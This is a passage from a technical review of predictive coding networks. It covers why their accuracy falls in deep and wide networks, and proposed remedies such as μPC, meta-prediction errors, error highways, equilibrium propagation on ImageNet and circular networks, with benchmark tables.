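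A physical network also has one circuit per unit, so it processes one example at a time unless the chip contains several copies of the network, whereas a GPU processes hundreds of examples together. Electrical noise is another problem, particularly where hidden errors are small, and real components never match exactly.

A physical circuit would settle to equilibrium, whereas the most accurate simulated networks so far have stayed close to the forward pass. Goemaere and colleagues see how little is known about PCNs at equilibrium as a key obstacle for chip designers. A chip that settles to equilibrium might mainly be a low-power way to do backpropagation, since *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* finds that the equilibrium gradients of suitably scaled networks approach backpropagation's when width far exceeds depth. Such a chip could still be valuable if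 it used much less energy.

Analog hardware for predictive coding is still a proposal. Goemaere and colleagues state that none exists yet, and Innocenti calls for researchers to design algorithms and hardware together.

*Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, finds that researchers have "only scarcely implemented" predictive coding on neuromorphic platforms, whose circuits imitate neurons. One system it describes runs on such hardware and reproduces eye-blink conditioning, in which an animal learns to blink at a signal that predicts a puff of air. The system needs far fewer neurons than other methods for the same task, which reduces its power consumption. But learning one association is much simpler than training a deep image classifier, where the savings from physical settling would matter most.

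## Instability in deep and wide networks and the proposed remedies

Standard predictive coding gets less accurate as networks get deeper, while backpropagation usually gets more accurate. In a deep predictive coding network (PCN), the output error barely reaches the early layers, errors can explode or vanish as they cross many weight matrices, and the activities take longer to settle. Since 2025, researchers have nearly closed the accuracy gap on image classifiers, mostly with methods whose weight updates are close to backpropagation's. Slow settling is still a problem wherever inference uses only local signals.

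### How accuracy falls with depth

Before 2024, researchers mostly tested predictive coding networks on small tasks of their own choosing and rarely compared results. The benchmark by Pinchetti and colleagues gave them a common set of tasks and a faster software library. The benchmark includes fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 128 units for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and deeper convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Pinchetti and colleagues searched widely for good settings for each algorithm and averaged the scores over five runs.

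On the fully connected networks, predictive coding matched backpropagation, with accuracies of about 98% on MNIST and 90% on FashionMNIST. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the convolutional networks. Each figure comes from whichever loss gave the higher accuracy, squared error or cross-entropy, and "best version" means the most accurate of all the predictive coding variants in the benchmark.

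| Network | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, best version | CIFAR-10, backpropagation | Tiny ImageNet, standard | Tiny ImageNet, best version | Tiny ImageNet, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.3 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| VGG-7 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| VGG-9 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 70.4 | 93.2 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 58.0 |

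Predictive coding did best with the shallowest of these networks and backpropagation with the deepest. Most of the best scores came from variants that weaken the target by clamping the output only a small part of the way from the network's prediction towards the label. These variants can also move the output slightly away from the label and reverse the weight change. Alternating between the two directions raised VGG-9's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.1% to 87.2%, but ResNet-18 reached only 55.3%.

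These scores were the starting point for later work, including error-based predictive coding.

### Energy stuck near the output

Signal decay affects a layer's energy even more than its error, because the energy depends on the square of the error.

Pinchetti and colleagues measured the energy in the layers of a three-layer network trained on FashionMNIST. With an inference step size of 1, the first hidden layer had about as much energy as the last layer. With a step size of 0.01, it had about a millionth as much. Signal decay can explain a gap of this size. By the approximate formula of Goemaere and colleagues, five steps of size 0.01 produce an error two layers back that is about a thousandth of the output error. Because energy is proportional to the square of the error, the energy there is about a millionth of the output layer's.

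In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the early layers had several orders of magnitude less energy than the later ones. By comparison, the squared error in backpropagation's backward pass was much more even across layers and stayed above 0.01 in all of them.

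If inference starts from zero activities instead of a forward pass, the clamped input creates a large error in the first layer too, so the energy is concentrated at both ends of the network.

Balancing the energy is not enough to solve the problem. In the three-layer network, a step size of 1 balanced the energy but made accuracy much worse, while the best accuracy came with small steps and a large imbalance.

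### Errors that explode or vanish

Some errors would be too large or too small even if inference ran forever. At equilibrium, each layer's error is the next layer's error multiplied by a matrix, so the error in an early layer is the output error multiplied by a long chain of matrices. Over 50 layers, only 0.5% of the error remains if each matrix shrinks it by 10%, and it grows more than a hundredfold if each matrix enlarges it by 10%.

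In *Stable and Scalable Deep Predictive Coding Networks with Meta-Prediction Errors*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) used dynamical mean-field theory, which predicts the typical behaviour of signals in large random networks. They found that the variance of the weights determines whether prediction errors explode or vanish. They treat exploding and vanishing errors as a separate problem from the concentration of errors at the ends of the network.

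The activities can also explode or vanish in the forward pass. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) point out that researchers had known this about ordinary networks for years but had overlooked it in PCNs. With standard starting weights, activities shrink with depth in fully connected networks and explode in networks with residual connections. In a linear residual network, each layer adds a random signal about as large as its input, so the squared size of the activities doubles at each layer and grows by a factor of about $10^{30}$ over 100 layers.

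Networks trained with backpropagation usually avoid this with normalisation layers, but these can interfere with settling in a PCN.

### Inference that becomes ill-conditioned

The condition number, which is the largest curvature of the energy divided by the smallest, measures how slowly inference settles. Innocenti and colleagues found that it grows much more with width and depth in networks with residual connections. They also found that it grew and sometimes spiked during one pass through MNIST in networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden layers. Using Adam to update the activities did not seem to help.

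A chain of equal weights shows why this problem is hard to fix at the same time as the others. The table covers a chain of 20 weights, with both ends clamped during inference.

| Each weight | Forward-pass output for an input of 1 | Error in the first layer at equilibrium, relative to the output error | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 161 |
| 2 | About 1,000,000 | About 500,000 | 8.5 |

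Weights of 0.5 or 2 make inference easy, but signals vanish or explode. Weights of 1 preserve the signals but make the condition number much higher, about 4,000 for 100 weights. Innocenti and colleagues found a similar trade-off in full networks. Two ways of choosing the starting weights kept the forward pass stable but made inference highly ill-conditioned in deep networks. The condition number has its ideal value of 1 only when every weight is zero, and such a network computes nothing.

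### Why width matters too

Pinchetti and colleagues found another instability in wide networks when they trained the weights with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Wider layers required smaller inference steps, and accuracy dropped to chance when the steps were too large. The problem did not occur with plain gradient descent or in networks trained with backpropagation.

They leave the cause open, but curvature is a likely one. Adam changes every weight by a similar amount, however small its gradient. In a layer with $N$ inputs and $N$ outputs, these changes can together shift the layer's overall gain by an amount proportional to $N$. A higher gain means sharper curvature, which lowers the largest stable inference step. Backpropagation has no inference phase, so this limit does not apply to it. Under the standard parameterisation, the outputs also grow with width, a related problem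 that affects both methods.

### Precision weighting and forward updates

Qi and colleagues address the energy imbalance with precisions that change during inference. In their best method, spiking precision, a layer's precision rises to $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the inference step size, for the single step in which the output error first reaches that layer, and then returns to 1. This precision cancels the step size, so the first signal arrives at full strength.

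On its own, this can damage the weight updates. In the example with one latent unit, the first step moves $z$ to 5, as in Z-IL, and the output error becomes $-6$. If the weights were updated now, the usual rule would change $w_2$ by $-6 \times 5 = -30$ before multiplying by the learning rate, whereas backpropagation would change it by 2. More inference steps would bring $z$ back, but a deep network with few steps has little time to recover.

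Qi and colleagues therefore also change the learning rule. Their forward updates measure each layer's error from the prediction that the network made in its initial forward pass:

$$\tilde\epsilon_l = x_l - \hat\mu_l .$$

Here $\hat\mu_l$ is the stored prediction and $x_l$ is the activity at the end of inference. In the example, the weight changes after one step are 4 for $w_1$ and 2 for $w_2$, exactly as in backpropagation. With further inference, the change in $w_1$ shrinks towards 0.8, while the change in $w_2$ stays at 2.

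They also adapt batch normalisation, which rescales activities using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. It keeps running averages of these statistics for use at test time. Inference processes the same batch many times, which could bias the averages, so the adapted version updates them only in the learning phase.

The table shows test accuracy in percent, with batch normalisation in every row.

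| Method | VGG-10, CIFAR-10 | VGG-10, CIFAR-100 | VGG-15, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 76.2 | 50.8 | 22.9 |
| Spiking precision only | 83.2 | 56.2 | 18.0 |
| Forward updates only | 79.4 | 60.3 | 28.6 |
| Both | 93.3 | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| Backpropagation | 92.7 | 71.3 | 53.2 |

On Tiny ImageNet, spiking precision alone did worse than standard predictive coding and forward updates alone helped only a little, but the two together matched backpropagation. Decaying precision, an alternative that fades gradually after the first signal, did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 when combined with forward updates but reached only 30.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Qi and colleagues report the best test accuracy from each training run, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

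The method gives up some locality, because each unit has to remember its initial prediction until the weights change and batch normalisation combines information from different examples. It reduced the energy imbalance only slightly, so better balance probably isn't the main reason for its success. A more likely reason is that the weight updates moved closer to backpropagation's.

Skip connections also cause a problem because errors that travel through them arrive before errors that take the main path. A later version of *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* adds auxiliary neurons to delay the faster errors, and reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation's on ResNets. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* gives the best ResNet-18 scores from this work as 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on CIFAR-100. In the benchmark, backpropagation scored 93.2%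 and 72.3%, and no version of predictive coding scored above 70.4% and 29.5%.

### μPC and 128-layer networks

μPC addresses the unstable forward pass. It uses the initial weights and layer factors of the mean-field parameterisation, together with the $1/\sqrt{L}$ scaling for residual networks. For hidden layers of width $N$ in a network of depth $L$, the combined factor is $1/\sqrt{NL}$.

In a linear residual network, the squared size of the activities now grows by a factor of about $1 + 1/L$ per layer instead of doubling. Over the whole network, it grows by a factor of about 2.7, regardless of depth.

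Innocenti and colleagues used μPC to train fully connected residual networks with up to 128 layers. Accuracy reached about 98% on MNIST after five passes through the data and about 89% on FashionMNIST in fewer than 15. The best learning rate and inference step size stayed roughly the same across widths and depths, so for FashionMNIST the team tuned an 8-layer network and reused its settings for the 128-layer one, which saves a lot of computation.

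The agreement between predictive coding and backpropagation in very wide networks does not fully explain these results. The deepest networks were only four times as wide as deep. In linear networks about 32 times as wide as deep, the equilibrated energy matched the loss at the start of training, but the gap between them grew during training.

μPC leaves inference ill-conditioned, both at the start and during training. It seems to work partly because the forward pass puts the activities much closer to equilibrium, at least in linear networks, where the equilibrium is known. Innocenti considers it unlikely to be the best parameterisation for PCNs. One reason is that the underlying theory also prescribes a scaling for Adam's learning rate, and networks that used this scaling never trained.

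Other methods avoid ill-conditioning by giving up local inference. Error-based predictive coding uses backward passes, and *SpatialPC* (2026) computes an exact gradient in a fixed number of reverse rounds, without a settling phase.

### Meta-prediction errors

Ha and colleagues combine a new objective for inference with control of the weights, in a method they call Meta-PCN. The objective uses errors of the prediction errors. At equilibrium, a hidden error equals the signal coming back from the next layer, so the difference between them measures how far the layer is from equilibrium:

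$$m_l = \epsilon_l - W_{l+1}^{\top}\big[f'(a_{l+1})\odot\epsilon_{l+1}\big].$$

In the example with one latent unit, this difference is $0 - 4 = -4$ after the forward pass and $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$ at equilibrium. Standard inference moves the activities in the direction $m_l$. Meta-PCN instead minimises the size of these meta-prediction errors, in a linearised form that simplifies the inference dynamics. This targets the uneven spread of errors. To stop errors from exploding or vanishing, the method also normalises the weights, which controls their variance.

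On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Meta-PCN clearly improved on conventional PCNs and beat backpropagation in most of the configurations that Ha and colleagues tested. The weight updates stay local, though each layer needs an extra set of error signals. The new objective does not obviously help with ill-conditioning. In a linear network, minimizing the squared meta-prediction errors by plain gradient descent would square the original condition number, raising it from 161 to about 26,000 for the chain of 20 unit weights.

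### Error highways

Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, send the output error straight to the hidden layers through fixed random matrices $V_l$. The activity update becomes

$$x_l \leftarrow x_l + \beta\Big(-\epsilon_l + W_{l+1}^{\top}\big[f'(a_{l+1})\odot\epsilon_{l+1}\big] - \kappa\,V_l\,\epsilon_L\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the highways. The new term acts at every inference step and has the same strength at every depth. Direct Kolen–Pollack feedback, by contrast, sends the output error to all layers only once, before inference begins. The network also normalises the activities before each layer, which keeps the forward pass stable. The weights change by the usual local rule.

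The test networks had 128 units per layer and no skip connections, so signals had to pass through every hidden layer to reach the output layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Layers | MNIST, standard | MNIST, highways | MNIST, backpropagation | FashionMNIST, standard | FashionMNIST, highways | FashionMNIST, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
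| 8 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 88.6 |
| 16 | 35.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 42.2 | 84.6 | 88.3 |
| 32 | 13.4 | 95.6 | 97.1 | 17.8 | 85.1 | 87.7 |
| 64 | 12.5 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 12.6 | 83.2 | 85.4 |
| 128 | 12.8 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 12.4 | 82.1 | 85.6 |

The standard network was the same except for the highways, which is good evidence that they account for the difference in results. At 64 layers, accuracy rose from near chance to a wide plateau as Mohammadi and Ororbia increased $\kappa$, then collapsed when the highways became strong enough to destabilise inference. Not every layer needs a highway. In a 32-layer network, accuracy was 95.6% with a highway to every layer and 93.1% with one to every fourth layer. With one to every tenth layer, it fell to 84.0% and varied widely between runs.

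But the highways only keep added depth from hurting performance. A four-layer network with standard predictive coding still beat a 128-layer network with highways on both datasets. Each hidden layer with a highway also needs a long-range connection to receive the output error, and the activities no longer settle at a minimum of the original energy. Where the ordinary error signal is negligible, learning probably resembles direct feedback alignment, which trains hidden layers with random projections of the output error and runs no inference.

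### Whether μPC trains its middle layers

Mohammadi and Ororbia also argue that μPC achieves good accuracy in very deep networks because its skip connections bypass layers that have barely learned. They tracked the errors in a 64-layer network and found that, under μPC, the output error took thousands of inference steps to reach the early layers. The original μPC experiments used only as many steps as there were hidden layers.

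In the 128-layer network of Goemaere and colleagues, most layers received no signal. The formula for signal decay is consistent with this. Even with a step size of 0.5, about the largest that is stable when weights preserve signals, an error 100 layers from the output would be less than a billionth of the output error after 128 steps. Adam can turn very small gradients into normal weight changes, but not if rounding has already reduced them to zero.

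The μPC paper predates this criticism, but one of its experiments is relevant. When Innocenti and colleagues cut inference to a single step, which can train only the last two weight matrices, performance fell, and it fell more in deeper networks. So the later inference steps do train something useful in earlier layers. This doesn't show that all 128 layers learn, and the criticism seems largely right for the layers nearest the input. Resetting the middle layers to their starting weights after training and measuring the drop in accuracy would test the criticism directly.

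A harder dataset would also help. A network with three hidden layers reaches 98% accuracy on MNIST, so a 128-layer network can match that without using most of its layers.

### Full-size ImageNet

The largest image task for a PCN so far is ImageNet at its usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer convolutional network on it for 50 passes through the data.

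Equilibrium propagation trains physical systems that settle into low-energy states. It leaves the output free and adds a small multiple $p$ of the loss to the energy, which pulls the output towards the target. The change in the equilibrium, divided by $p$, estimates the loss gradient. In a PCN with a squared-error loss, this pull affects the hidden layers in the same way as giving the output error a precision of $p/(1+p)$, so a weak pull keeps the activities near the forward pass.

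Kerjan and colleagues got the best results by letting the network settle twice, once with the output pulled towards the target and once with it pushed away, and estimating the gradient from both states. In the example with one latent unit, backpropagation changes $w_1$ by 4. A pull with $p = 0.01$ gives 3.81, and a push of the same strength gives 4.21. Their average is 4.01, so most of the bias cancels.

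| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Pull and push for every example | 33.8% | 13.2% |
| Pull or push, chosen at random | 34.7% | 14.0% |
| Backpropagation | 32.4% | 12.2% |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's top-ranked label is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct label isn't among its five highest-ranked. The remaining gap to backpropagation is about 1.5 percentage points in top-1 error and 1 point in top-5 error. Adding two skip connections to the network made little difference to either method. Both methods are much less accurate than modern image classifiers, which are much larger and deeper.

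The choice of perturbation mattered more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, weakly clamping the output worked about as well as adding the loss to the energy. On ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, adding a cross-entropy loss was clearly better, except when Kerjan and colleagues used only the pull towards the target.

This method deliberately stays close to backpropagation, so it shows that a PCN can compute useful gradients at this scale, but not that settling under a fully clamped label works there. It needs about as many inference steps as the network has layers. Rounding limits how weak the pull can be, although strengths down to 0.0002 worked in a five-layer network. Kerjan and colleagues expect deeper residual networks with batch normalisation to do better but to need much longer inference. They also doubt that analog hardware could run this kind of PCN efficiently.

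### Circular networks

A network can also gain depth by reusing a few layers. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* joins the first and last hidden layers of a short network to form a loop. The input enters at one layer of the loop, and the output layer takes its input from the loop. A single forward pass cannot find the equilibrium, so the network settles by repeatedly updating the activities around the loop. Each sweep around the loop acts like another pass through the same layers. Errors cross at most four hidden layers, while the depth of the computation can grow with the number of sweeps.

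At equilibrium, the loop gives the same output as a deep equilibrium model, which applies one block of layers repeatedly until its result stops changing. Computing the exact gradient for such a model requires solving a linear system that involves every unit. The circular network avoids this by using equilibrium propagation. Its weight updates approach the exact gradient as the pull on the output weakens, provided the network settles fully both with and without the pull.

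For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network had a two-layer loop, a three-layer image encoder and 1.5 million parameters, far fewer than ResNet-18. Ten sweeps gave it an effective depth of 23 layers. Accuracy was 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. When the output layer received input from both loop layers instead of one, accuracy rose to 93.5% and 72.4%, probably because the output error then reached both layers directly.

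A larger version scored 39.3% on the reduced ImageNet images, compared with 39.2% for a deep equilibrium model. The larger version beat the other PCNs in that comparison, but the five-layer network of Kerjan and colleagues had already reached 40.0% on this dataset without a loop. Recurrence saves parameters on CIFAR but hasn't yet improved the best result on a larger image task.

Sudoku is a better test of recurrence because each deduction may depend on many earlier ones. The puzzles had 17 to 34 cells filled in, and a solution counted only if all 81 cells were correct. The standard circular network had 1.1 million parameters and settled for 1,500 sweeps. A recursive version had 105,000 parameters and settled 32 times, each time receiving its previous answer as an extra input.

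| Test | Standard loop | Recursive version |
|---|---|---|
| All puzzles, one attempt | 68.2% | 85.7% |
| All puzzles, best of 1,024 attempts | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Hardest puzzles, one attempt | 18% | 45% |
| Hardest puzzles, best of 1,024 attempts | 87% | 95% |

For the repeated attempts, the researchers permuted the digits in 1,024 ways, solved each version and kept the network's highest-confidence answer. This selection used neither the correct answers nor the rules of Sudoku, but the high scores took a great deal of computation. The standard loop took more sweeps to solve puzzles that needed longer chains of deduction (rank correlation 0.85), which suggests that settling carried out some of the deductions in sequence. In the recursive version, the correlation was only 0.32, and most puzzles were correct after the first stage.

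The language experiments are the largest yet for predictive coding. The network was a single transformer block applied in a loop, with 8.7 million parameters and a context of 128 tokens. It trained on 48.1 million tokens from either TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, or WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), averaged over three runs.

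| Dataset | Circular predictive coding | Deep equilibrium model |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| WikiText-103 | 110.8 | 112.6 |

Estimating the gradient with predictive coding caused no measurable loss in performance compared with the deep equilibrium model, which had the same architecture and used the exact gradient at its fixed point. This comparison doesn't measure the gap to a standard transformer trained with backpropagation, which would have separate weights for each layer and wouldn't need to settle to a fixed point. The loop also needs limits on its weights to converge, and those limits could restrict what both models learn.

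In these experiments, ordinary sweeps again settled too slowly to the equilibrium with the output pulled towards the target, so the researchers replaced them with an approximate Newton step, which uses the curvature of the energy. Each Newton step took 150 iterations on TinyStories and 400 on WikiText-103. Large language models have thousands of times more parameters and train on trillions of tokens, so hundreds of iterations per weight update would be impractical at that scale on ordinary hardware.
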